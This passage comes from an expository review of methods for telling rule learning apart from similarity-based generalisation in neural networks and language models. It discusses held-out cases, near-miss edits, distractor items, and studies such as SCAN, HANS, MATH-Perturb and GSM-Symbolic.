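For parity, Gray counted a run as successful if the model predicted at least 70 per cent of the hidden cells correctly. The other results in the table come from Rule D, a more complicated rule in which each cell depends on five cells. Eight of its 32 patterns were hidden.

| Rule | Training | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on hidden cells |
|---|---|---|---|
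| Parity | 50 passes through the data, each of the 8 patterns hidden in turn | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Parity | 220 passes, 6 of the patterns | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Rule D | 50 passes, predictions fed back as probabilities | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D | 50 passes, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 before being fed back | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D | one step only, nothing fed back | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

The two parity rows do not cover the same patterns. All eight successes in the short training came from two patterns, which Gray did not run again. On the other six, longer training raised the number of successes from 0 to 47 out of 60. All ten runs succeeded on four of those patterns, while three succeeded on one of the remaining two and four on the other.

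Accuracy on the hidden parity pattern stayed near zero until the transformer got about 85 per cent of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Like the pigeons in the patterning test, it at first consistently gave the answer that resemblance predicts. It stopped giving that answer only when its other predictions were accurate enough for the later errors to be informative.

The results for Rule D suggest that the indirect signal accounts for the higher accuracy. Without it, accuracy was about 62.5 per cent, the same as always guessing the most common output. However, the proof that similarity must fail applies only to parity, so the clearest evidence for the role of the training signal and against similarity comes from different rules.

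Gray's experiment rules out resemblance between input patterns as the source of the answer, but it does not require the transformer to extend a rule from seven cases to an eighth. A plain table with eight adjustable entries, trained through the same chain of predictions, could also fill in its missing entry, because only the right value avoids later errors. It could do this without using the fact that the other seven entries follow parity.

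The experiment is an existence proof, so one clear success is enough, and several runs reached 100 per cent. It refutes the claim that transformers can never do more than interpolate between their training cases. Gray states that it does not establish how often large language models go beyond interpolation, or whether ordinary text provides indirect clues as consistent as the automaton's.

### New combinations of known parts

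A third way to remove similar cases is to train a model on all the parts of a problem but withhold certain combinations. The best-known example is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). SCAN pairs simple commands with the actions they call for, so "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, along with every kind of command for verbs such as "walk" and "run". The test consists of commands like "jump twice". A later split withholds all commands that combine "around" with "right".

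The recurrent networks of the time scored almost perfectly on random splits but failed badly on these two splits. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) attributes both results to fuzzy generalisation by similarity. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that several specialised methods had solved both splits by then, but that conventional networks still struggled.

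The training data in the jump split do not fully determine the rule. Nothing in them requires "jump" to combine with "twice" the way "walk" does, so a learner has to assume that a verb it has met only alone behaves like other verbs. People readily assume this, but a network with no experience of other languages has little reason to. Lake and Baroni later criticised their first splits, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts, and with a colleague proposed new ones that only rearrange familiar words.

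Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, supplied the missing assumption through training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In each task, the network receives worked examples in its input and must translate new phrases. Because the word meanings change from task to task, the network cannot memorise them and gets practice in working out new languages.

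A version of this method, using a transformer of the same general type, cut the error rate on SCAN's jump split from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent. It did not help on the split that tests longer action sequences, where the error rate was 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni also compared the method with people. Twenty-five participants saw 14 examples from an invented language and translated ten new phrases, including some with a word they had seen only on its own. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best of ten training runs produced a network that translated all ten phrases correctly.

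### Retesting the meta-learned network

Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks do not explain why someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Two groups have since re-examined the published network.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during development, 179 used a combination of operations that also appeared in the 100,000 training languages, differing only in which words and colours stood for what. The network could therefore have succeeded on these by storing the combinations. This objection does not apply to the language that people and the network both learned, because Lake and Baroni had kept its combination of operations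 out of training under any relabelling. Woydt and colleagues also found outright failures, including a language in which the network translated only 41 per cent of phrases correctly, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the network on the language that people had learned. They kept the 14 examples, generated 100 new phrases at random and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

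One of the phrases the network failed on differs by a single word from a phrase it had translated correctly in the original test. The language has operations that can be called "surround", "after" and "thrice". The original phrase had the form "red surround red after red thrice", where red was the colour the network had seen only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first word to give "blue surround red after red thrice". The network gave the correct answer, three reds followed by blue, red, blue, in 46 per cent of cases.

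The original phrase was a poor test because its answer is six red circles whether a learner applies "surround" first, as it should, or last. The variant gives a different answer for each order. The network gave the answer for the wrong order in about a quarter of cases, and another 30 per cent of its answers fit no order.

Lake and Baroni appear not to have published a reply. In correspondence with Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case the failure was specific to one order. Shuffling raised the score on the variant from 46 to 64 per cent. However, the order of the examples is irrelevant to the rules of the language, so a learner that had extracted those rules should not be affected by it.

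Less surprisingly, the network also could not learn an operation that repeats a circle nine times, because training had included only operations with outputs of two to eight circles. Lake and Baroni had stated in their paper that the method does not extend to tasks unlike those in training. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any outputs of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, even though its training included both shorter and longer outputs. The missing length was within the range covered by training, much like the missing square in the addition table. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on any of the new phrases. People had made errors on about a fifth of the original phrases, so a fair comparison would need human scores on the new ones too.

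### Checking that the data are sufficient

When a model fails on the removed cases, researchers can check whether the data caused the failure by giving the same data to a program that searches for rules. Gray did this in a second experiment. A transformer received five numbers and had to infer which two operations linked the first four, then apply the same operations with the fifth. The seven possible operations formed 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld one pair at a time. Across all 49, the transformer averaged 41.8 per cent on the withheld pair, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best similarity-based method.

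The transformer's scores ranged from 9.2 to 73.2 per cent. Gray attributes one low score, 28.2 per cent, to an operation in the pair that discards information, leaving too few constraints to determine the answer. But Gray also wrote a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training data and then tried every pair, and it scored 99.8 per cent on the same problem. The program had an advantage because it was written to look for two operations in sequence. Even so, the training data contained the necessary information, and the transformer did not make full use of it.

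Woydt and colleagues point out that some of Lake and Baroni's test phrases are ambiguous. "Blue before red twice" could mean blue, red, red or blue, red, blue, red, and the examples only weakly indicate which is intended. An answer that follows the unintended reading is not evidence against rule learning.

Researchers can also remove a whole rule, which leaves nothing in the training data to determine it. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) did this with a well-known type of intelligence test, in which the solver works out how a grid of figures changes and chooses the missing one. It left one or two rules out of training and found that models that did well on familiar patterns broke down on new combinations of rules. A model in this position has to work out the missing rule from the test puzzle itself, and it could fail to do so even if it had learned every rule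 it was trained on.

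## Near-miss items: small changes that alter the correct answer

A test builder can remove the similar examples that a model needs to answer by analogy, or keep them and write near misses, which are questions that closely resemble those examples but have different answers. In parity tasks, every neighbour of an item is a near miss, because changing one bit changes the answer. Near misses are rare in most tasks, so test builders have to construct them.

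### Winston's arch

Near misses were first used to teach a program. *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT report, republished as a book chapter in 1975, describes a program that learns concepts such as "arch" from scenes built with toy blocks. The program started from a description of a single arch, such as two upright blocks with a third across them. Further arches made the description more general. If the top piece was a brick in one arch and a wedge in another, its shape could not matter.

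Near misses made the description stricter. Suppose the teacher pushes the two uprights together, leaves the third block on top and labels the scene "not an arch". The scene differs from the stored arch only in that the uprights touch, so the program now requires that they don't. If the top block lies on the ground instead, the program now requires that the uprights support it. A scene with both faults would be much less useful, because the program could not identify which fault mattered.

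When a test item differs from a known case in only one respect, a wrong answer suggests that the model missed that difference.

### Knowing the rule and still making the error

A learner who makes errors on near misses may still have a rule, as Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed in 1991. They gave people an explicit rule for sorting imaginary animals. As Hahn and Chater report it, an animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. People who knew this rule still made errors on new animals that looked like an old animal from the other category.

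Near misses are easy to build from rules of this kind, and the same edit can change the answer for one animal but not for another. An animal with all three features is still a builder if it loses its spots, but an animal with only spots and long legs is no longer one.

*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes later experiments in which resemblance affected people who hardly made any errors. The experimenters told participants a perfectly reliable rule about three features of a drawing, showed them 12 examples three times each, and asked them to classify 96 new drawings. Half of the new drawings fitted the rule and, independently, half resembled the examples in features the rule did not mention, such as body shape. Judging by resemblance alone would have given 50 per cent correct. Participants made errors on only 5 to 9 per cent of the drawings, so they were clearly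 applying the rule. Yet they recognised that a drawing fitted the rule faster if it also looked like an example.

Telling participants after each answer whether they were right did not remove the effect of resemblance. Brumby and Hahn simulated the task with a program that chose on each trial between a rule and a memory of examples. Resemblance changed the program's response time by 5 milliseconds when it used only the rule and by 199 milliseconds when it used only the examples, but with only the examples about half of its answers were wrong. With feedback, the program learned to avoid the examples and the effect shrank, whereas in people it persisted.

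A raised error rate on near misses shows that resemblance influences a model's answers. To argue that the model lacks the rule, a researcher must also show that the errors are about as frequent as they would be if the model relied on resemblance alone.

### Building a pair of edits

Suppose a courier delivers parcels under 5 kg for free, and a model has learned that a 4 kg parcel ships free. A fair near-miss test takes four steps.

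1. Choose a known case, either from the training data or from the examples in the prompt, and check that the model answers it correctly. Otherwise there is no old answer for the model to copy.
2. Make the smallest edit that changes the correct answer. Here, 4 kg becomes 6 kg.
3. Make an equally large edit that leaves the correct answer alone. Here, 4 kg becomes 2 kg.
4. Match the two edited questions for length, for how common their words are and for plausibility. A parcel of 6,000 kg would also change the answer, but the model might stumble over it simply because it is odd.

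The answer-preserving edit is easy to leave out, and then the result is ambiguous.

| Learner | 6 kg (correct answer: not free) | 2 kg (correct answer: free) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | not free | free |
| Copies the answer to the known case | free | free |
| Changes its answer after any edit | not free | not free |
| Guesses | either | either |

If the 6 kg question is the only test item, a model that reacts to any change looks like a rule learner. A model that gets confused by any edit may get the question wrong, and a researcher could mistake the error for copying.

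A little algebra shows how much the pair adds. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model applies the rule on a share *r* of items, copies the known answer on a share *c*, changes its answer regardless on a share *d* and guesses on the remaining share *g*. Then:

accuracy after answer-changing edits = *r* + *d* + *g*/2

accuracy after answer-preserving edits = *r* + *c* + *g*/2

The four shares add up to 1, so the two accuracies add up to 1 + *r*, and subtracting 1 from their sum gives *r*, the share of rule-like answers. Subtracting the answer-changing accuracy from the answer-preserving accuracy gives *c* − *d*, the excess of copying over indiscriminate change. A model that scores 90 per cent after answer-changing edits has *r* = 0.8 if it also scores 90 per cent after answer-preserving edits, but *r* = 0.1 if it scores 20 per cent after them. The calculation assumes that the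 shares are the same for both kinds of edit, which is why the matching in step 4 matters.

Recent studies use parts of this design. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts from mathematics questions that a model can answer without writing out any reasoning. It then either changes one number slightly, which alters the answer, or paraphrases the question, which leaves the answer unchanged. A model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer after the number changes. A paraphrase usually alters more of the wording than a new number does, so if a model answers the paraphrase correctly but fails when the number changes, the size of the edit can hardly be the reason.

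*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses only edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. In each of its 677 pairs of school mathematics problems, the variant changes the characters' names or how a quantity is written, such as "$5" or "5 dollars". To measure how sensitive a model is to these edits, the paper counts the pairs in which the model solves the original but not the variant. This count cannot detect copying, because a model that recognised each problem and repeated a memorised answer would get every variant right.

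### From sentence pairs to competing concepts

The best-known early near-miss test for language models is HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The doctor paid the actor" does not, although it uses the same words as the valid conclusion. BERT, a leading language model at the time, had scored about 84 per cent on an ordinary test of this skill. On the HANS items where the conclusion did not follow, BERT scored under 20 per cent on each of the three main types, while guessing would have scored 50. Even if BERT had answered all the other items correctly, the formula above would put its share of rule-like answers below 0.2.

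HANS does not show that BERT was comparing sentences with stored examples. BERT may have been following a wrong rule, that a conclusion follows if all its words occur in the premise, which most of the relevant training examples happened to fit. When the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training data, the models did much better.

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed making near misses a routine part of testing. They asked experts to edit items from ten existing language test sets by hand, in small ways that usually changed the correct answer. They called each original with its variants a contrast set. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the variants than on the originals. They also counted how often a model got every item in a contrast set right. A model that changes its answer after every edit can still do well on this stricter score unless the set includes an edit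 that should leave the answer alone.

A program can also produce near misses if the possible rules are known. *CURI* (2021), a benchmark for learning concepts from a few examples, shows a model scenes of two to five objects, some of which fit a hidden concept. To build a problem, the program picks a concept and five scenes that fit it, then looks for other concepts that fit the same five scenes. It uses scenes that fit one of these other concepts but not the true one as hard negatives. For example, the true concept might be that all objects are purple and none is in the far-right column. The five scenes also fit the simpler concept "all objects are purple", so an all-purple scene with one object in the far-right column is a hard negative.

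The alternative is to draw the negatives at random. Every concept in CURI is true of at most 10 per cent of all scenes, so a model that had learned the simpler concept would still correctly reject roughly nine out of ten random negatives. But it would wrongly accept every hard negative built from that concept. These hard negatives are near misses in Winston's sense, because they show which of several rules a learner has adopted. They distinguish rule learning from analogy only if their scenes also look like the positive examples overall, which the procedure does not check.

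### When the familiar method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made near misses out of difficult competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 problems from MATH, a widely used test set, in two ways. A simple edit changed the answer but not the method of solution. A hard edit changed about as little text, but the original method no longer worked. To check that edited problems still resembled their originals, Huang and colleagues used a standard text-similarity measure to search for each original among all 279. The original almost always ranked first, for both kinds of edit.

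In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, and 20 of them qualify (ten possible people in the middle, two directions), so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of the failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

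All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse after hard edits than after simple ones. The table compares two of them with newer models that *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested on the 115 benchmark problems that come from MATH's test set.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Huang and colleagues) | 64.4% | 63.5% | 41.7% |
| o1-mini (Huang and colleagues) | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |
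| Qwen2.5-14B, trained further on mathematics (Song and colleagues) | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B (Song and colleagues) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Song and colleagues) | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (Song and colleagues) | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

The newer models are open and fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Even so, the gap between simple and hard edits is 10 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with 20 for o1-mini, which was once a leading reasoning model.

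It is unclear how much of the gap comes from resemblance, because the hard edits also made the problems harder. Huang and colleagues explicitly asked for new problems that required deeper understanding, and greater difficulty lowers scores by itself. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to make them harder without trying to invalidate a familiar method, and models lost on average 21.7 per cent of their original score. A better control for MATH-Perturb would be a set of equally hard problems that don't resemble well-known ones. If models did better on those than on the hard edits, resemblance would be the likely reason.

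Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all to hard edits of problems that the model had solved in the original or simple version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40 per cent) and five of Claude's (25 per cent) to memorisation, meaning that the model ignored the changed condition or applied the old technique without checking that it still fitted. For 15 of the 18 models, answers that matched the original problem's solution made up less than 10 per cent of the errors on hard edits. The models more often carried over the method or an assumption than the old answer. The distance between a wrong answer and the correct one does not show which method the model used.

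Song and colleagues looked for this reuse in the written solutions. They had a language model label each step with one or more of eleven kinds of mathematical move, such as splitting into cases or working backward, and compared the mix of moves in the original and edited problems. On a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap, Qwen3-8B's solutions shifted by 0.043 after simple edits and 0.066 after hard ones. All six models shifted more after hard edits, and the difference was already present in the first five steps. A lower score on the edited problems therefore does not prove that a model reused its original approach. But the eleven categories are broad, so a model could change its mix of moves and still apply a formula that no longer holds.

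Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all models with the simple edits, but with the hard edits it helped on some problems and hurt on others. In the large commercial models, the newly solved problems amounted to 24 to 40 per cent of the number of earlier errors, and the newly failed ones to 18 to 40 per cent of that number. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 points. Some of these reversals must be chance, since Claude both passed and failed the round-table problem on repeated attempts. Repeating the test with an unrelated worked example in the prompt would show how many are due to chance.

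### Near misses planted in a search

Search programs often use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar lists. Such a program returns the text whose list is closest to the query's, so it is a nearest-neighbour method by design. A near-miss test can show which kind of similarity the embeddings capture.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, gave two such programs 500 competition problems and had them search 117,088 texts for the same problem in different words. The collection also contained near misses that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. The programs ranked the correct text first for 12.2 and 8.6 per cent of problems when it was lightly disguised, and for none when it was heavily disguised. Between 84 and 98 per cent of the wrong first choices were near misses included for that problem. In one case,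 a copy that differed only in a reversed inequality sign ranked first, and the correct text, with renamed variables, ranked fourth.

A score of zero is less bad than it sounds, because the test pits an almost verbatim copy against a thorough rewording. Rashid and Kellis suggest a simple check for this. They re-sorted each program's ten best results by crude overlap of words and characters, which made the results slightly worse for lightly disguised problems. When they did the same with records of a software agent carrying out household tasks, where nobody had arranged the wording to mislead, re-sorting closed 26 to 36 per cent of the gap between how often a correct record came first and how often one was in the top ten. Builders of near-miss tests can use the same check, because if a program that only counts shared words does well, the items do not set resemblance against the rule.

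Language models that picked one text from the ten best results did better, but unevenly. Using results from the embedding program that had ranked 12.2 per cent of the lightly disguised texts first, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the figure to about 62 per cent. With heavy disguise, Haiku reached only 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 25 per cent. Part of Gemini's improvement may come from memory, because with this program's results it gained about 20 points more on famous competitions than on the rest.

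### Scores below chance

A model that reliably scores below 50 per cent on two-choice questions must have learned something that leads it to the wrong answer, as the pigeons did in the patterning test. On near misses, the likely cause is copying, since the known answer is always wrong there. A score of 50 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could come from guessing or from an even mixture of copying and following the rule.

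A score below chance is also informative only if the shortfall is too large to be luck. In the household records, Rashid and Kellis required the correct record to involve a different object and a different container from the query. Chance was 14.1 per cent, and the three embedding programs scored 11.0, 8.5 and 6.8 per cent. With 118 queries, 11.0 per cent is 13 correct choices, compared with about 17 expected by chance, and luck could easily explain that difference. The lowest score, 8 correct choices, is harder to explain by luck.

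Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a much clearer case in language models during training. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer, so the two sentences are near misses. Dahiya and Blondin compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names. They tested the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. These models scored near 50 per cent at first, then fell well below that and later rose to almost 100.

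The version with 160 million parameters scored lowest, at 31.7 per cent, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Nine more training runs, with different random starts or a different order of data, also all fell below chance, to an average of 27.7 per cent. The score was 34.2 per cent with new names and sentence patterns. Meanwhile, the model steadily improved at predicting ordinary text, so its overall progress did not reveal the problem.

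At the lowest point, the model preferred the name that occurred twice. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this preference to components that copied the repeated name. When they changed the name these components read at its first mention, the components' support shifted to the new name. The errors disappeared after other components developed that lower the probability of the repeated name.

This copying differs from exemplar-based generalisation because the model was repeating a word from the sentence it was given and did not need to remember a similar training sentence. To find out whether a below-chance score comes from stored cases, researchers have to vary the training data as well as the question. The result also depends on when the model is tested, since testing at step 2,000 would have revealed a consistent error that the model no longer made at the end of training.

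## Distractor items: irrelevant material that invites a wrong answer

A distractor adds something that could draw a model toward a wrong answer but, unlike a near-miss edit, leaves the correct answer unchanged. Shape was the distractor in the category-learning experiments. Test builders can also add a distractor to a single question, either as a wrong answer option that resembles the question or as an irrelevant statement in the question itself.

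A learner that applies the rule should ignore both the planted option and the irrelevant statement. A learner that goes by resemblance should choose the planted option and work the irrelevant statement into its answer the way earlier questions used similar statements. These predictions are about which wrong answer the learner gives, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence for them.

### The bee and the hive

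In *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy*, Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues (2022) wrote a set of analogy questions for adults. One is "Tarantula is to spider as bee is to what?" The correct answer is "insect", because a tarantula is a kind of spider and a bee is a kind of insect. The researchers paired it with a wrong answer, either "hive", which is more closely associated with "bee" than "insect" is, or "yellow", which is less closely associated.

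Psychologists call such questions verbal analogies, which is confusing here because a solver who works out how the first two words are related and applies that relation to the third is following a rule. A solver who uses analogy in the sense of overall resemblance goes straight from "bee" to "hive".

People did worse when the wrong option was a close associate. The effect was larger for relations of cause or of part and whole than for categories, possibly because those relations narrow down the answer less. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, gave the same questions to two models and compared their scores with the human average of about 84 per cent. FastText, which represents every word by a fixed list of numbers, scored 63 per cent with close associates and 77 per cent with the others. A version of BERT that they had trained on other verbal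 analogies scored 68 and 70 per cent. The two models were almost equally accurate overall, but the wrong option seemed to affect FastText much more. The set is small, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The choice of wrong options can change how well a model scores. In *VASR*, Bitton, Yosef and colleagues (2023) built picture puzzles in which, for example, a man in the first picture becomes a monkey in the second. The third picture shows a man feeling cold, so the answer is a monkey feeling cold. A model that ignores the third picture may choose the wrong option that shows a monkey doing something else, while a model that ignores the change may choose one of those that resemble the third picture but contain no monkey. Image models chose correctly about 86 per cent of the time when the wrong options were random and 53 per cent when they were designed this way. People scored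 90 per cent.

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) asked language models which of two stories had the same moral as a third. When the right story had little else in common with the third, GPT-4 scored below chance unless the prompt included solved examples.

A planted option can also attract someone who has found the rule. In Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski (2022), *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*, adults solved picture versions of these questions with several kinds of wrong option. Objects associated with the third picture distracted them most, but options that fitted the relation without fitting the case also caused errors. For example, a rose gets its energy from the sun, and the solver has to choose where a rabbit gets its energy. One wrong option is a hot dog, which is food, but not for rabbits. Someone who picks it has probably worked out the relation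 and then applied it carelessly.

### Answering without the first half of the question

In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) compared eight language models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12. The questions came from an online learning game and had five options, all associated with the third term of the analogy. Asked "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to what?", where the third term is "chicken", a young child may well say "egg" instead of "chicken coop". Strongly associated wrong options made questions harder for the children and for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

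Johnson and colleagues then removed the first pair of words, leaving only "chicken is to what?". A model can answer this version only by association or by guessing, so its choices show which answers association favors. The table splits the full questions by whether the model answered the shortened version correctly. The third column is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Correct from the third word alone | Full question, where association had been right | Full question, where association had been wrong |
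|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | about 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | about 91% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | about 91% | 73% |
| Aya | 49% | about 80% | 54% |

A model that always ignored the first pair would repeat its earlier choices, scoring 100 per cent in the third column and 0 in the last. A model that used only the relation would score about the same in both columns, if the questions were equally hard. The three strongest models' scores are much closer to the second pattern.

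Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The scores from the third word alone are weak support for this, because adults also got 57 per cent that way, and a solver that can answer without the first pair may still use it when it is there. The scores do show that about half of the questions cannot separate the two kinds of solver, because the correct answer is also the obvious associate. Seven-year-olds scored only 15 per cent on the questions in Claude's last column, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

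The models' wrong answers also agreed only loosely with the children's. GPT-4o's and Gemini's were somewhat closer to adults', although only four adults had answered each question. Strong associates can therefore lower the scores of two groups even when the groups don't make the same mistakes.

### Do the errors fall on the planted option?

If a question has one correct option and three wrong ones, one of which is the planted distractor, a model that guesses will put about a third of its errors on the distractor. Out of 30 errors, that is about 10. Chance would put 16 or more there only about 2 per cent of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for 16. If the count is 11, there is no sign that the distractor attracted the model, however low the model's accuracy.

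*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that take images as well as text. One task was to recognise a block figure after a rotation. The other was to predict where the holes would be in a sheet of paper that had been folded, punched and unfolded. In each question, one wrong option closely resembled the correct answer.

Across all models, the share of errors that fell on the lookalike did not differ reliably from a third in either task (p = 0.44 and 0.52, so chance alone would produce differences this large about half the time). Sinha and colleagues also tested 75 questions individually. Eight were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about four, but none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People's errors did lean towards the lookalike in paper folding (p = 0.014), with weaker evidence of the same in rotation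 (p = 0.073).

Sinha and colleagues take this as evidence that the lookalikes had not misled the models. But most of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and guesses spread evenly across the options, whatever they are. The people were right about 80 per cent of the time, so their errors could reflect a method that sometimes fails. Pooling the models may also hide differences between them. In the rotation task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the lookalike in 27 per cent of its errors and InternVL3.5 in 45 per cent, although with so few errors per model this range may be due to chance.

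Even if errors had clearly concentrated on these lookalikes, the result would have been hard to interpret. Unlike "hive", which resembles the question, the lookalikes resemble the correct answer, so a solver who rotates the figure almost correctly might choose one too. An option planted to test for reliance on resemblance should be close to the question and far from anything that a small mistake in applying the rule would produce.

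### An extra sentence in the problem

The best-known tests with irrelevant statements use GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC from 100 of these problems. They made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence, for a total of 58,052 questions. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The irrelevant addition is that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago.

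The OpenAI models of the time consistently solved no more than 18 per cent of the problems that they had solved in the original form. This scoring is severe, because a model with a 95 per cent chance of solving each of 40 variations, independently, would solve all 40 only 13 per cent of the time. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the models relied on resemblance. Irrelevant sentences tended to cause more errors if they stayed on the problem's topic, reused a character's name and contained a number similar in size to those in the problem. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

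In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which included a set of "no-op" items. Each contains a statement that sounds relevant but requires no operation. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

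The small model Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points lower on these items than on ordinary GSM8K problems. GPT-4o fell from about 95 to 63 per cent and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from about 95 to 77. Accuracy improved little when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement. The Apple team argued that models turn statements into operations by matching patterns from their training data. The answer 185 supports this better than a random slip such as 187 would, because a model would get 185 by treating the remark like the subtractions in similar problems.

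### Would a careful reader subtract the kiwis?

People normally assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. In a school problem, "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, so a reader might leave out the small kiwis and answer 185 without making an arithmetic error. The Apple team reported no scores for people, so we don't know how many would do this. One OpenAI researcher objected at the time that better prompts would probably fix the models' failures.

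One test would be to reword the question as "How many kiwis does Oliver have, counting those of every size?" If the errors disappear, the ambiguity probably caused them. If a model still subtracts five, its answer is hard to defend as a reasonable reading.

Later reasoning models still made similar errors in 2025, but less often in some tests. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues appended short, unrelated texts to mathematics problems, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. These texts roughly tripled DeepSeek-R1's error rate, from about 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, but the model still solved the great majority of problems. The resemblance account also fits the cat remark poorly, since the remark contains no number and resembles nothing in a mathematics problem.

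Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models simple counting questions that included useless details. For example, a model is told that you have an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and is then asked how many fruits you have. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted by the details but more easily misled when a simple question was framed like a well-known problem. This second weakness is closer to analogy, because the familiar framing suggests a familiar method. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results may overstate how easily the strongest systems of 2026 are distracted.

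### Length, spacing and attention

A distractor sentence adds irrelevant material, but it also makes the question longer and can move the useful facts further apart. Either change could cause errors in a model that has learned the rule but loses track of the rule's inputs.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, built a counting test in which the model reads a passage and reports how many cats are in it, while similar animals such as dogs serve as distractors. The test uses every combination of six correct counts, three levels of distractors, four passage lengths and three ways of spacing the animals. Each of the 216 combinations has 20 passages, for a total of 4,320. This design allows comparisons between passages that differ only in their distractors.

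The competing explanations predict different errors in such a design. Suppose a model must count the cats in a passage that contains three cats and two dogs. If it lumps similar animals together, it should tend to answer five, and its answers should rise with the number of dogs. If it loses track of the cats, it should do worse in long passages with widely spaced cats, even when there are no dogs.

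Garcia reports no separate accuracies for distractors, length or spacing, so it is not yet known which of them matters. On passages with one to nine cats, Qwen3-8B picked the correct digit only 13.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Yet a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity gave the correct count for 98.7 per cent of the passages. After Garcia fine-tuned a small set of added weights in the part of the model that moves information between words, the model wrote the correct count about 96 per cent of the time. The original errors therefore seem to have come largely from a failure to turn the count into an answer, though a researcher who saw only the wrong digits could have attributed them to the dogs in the passages.

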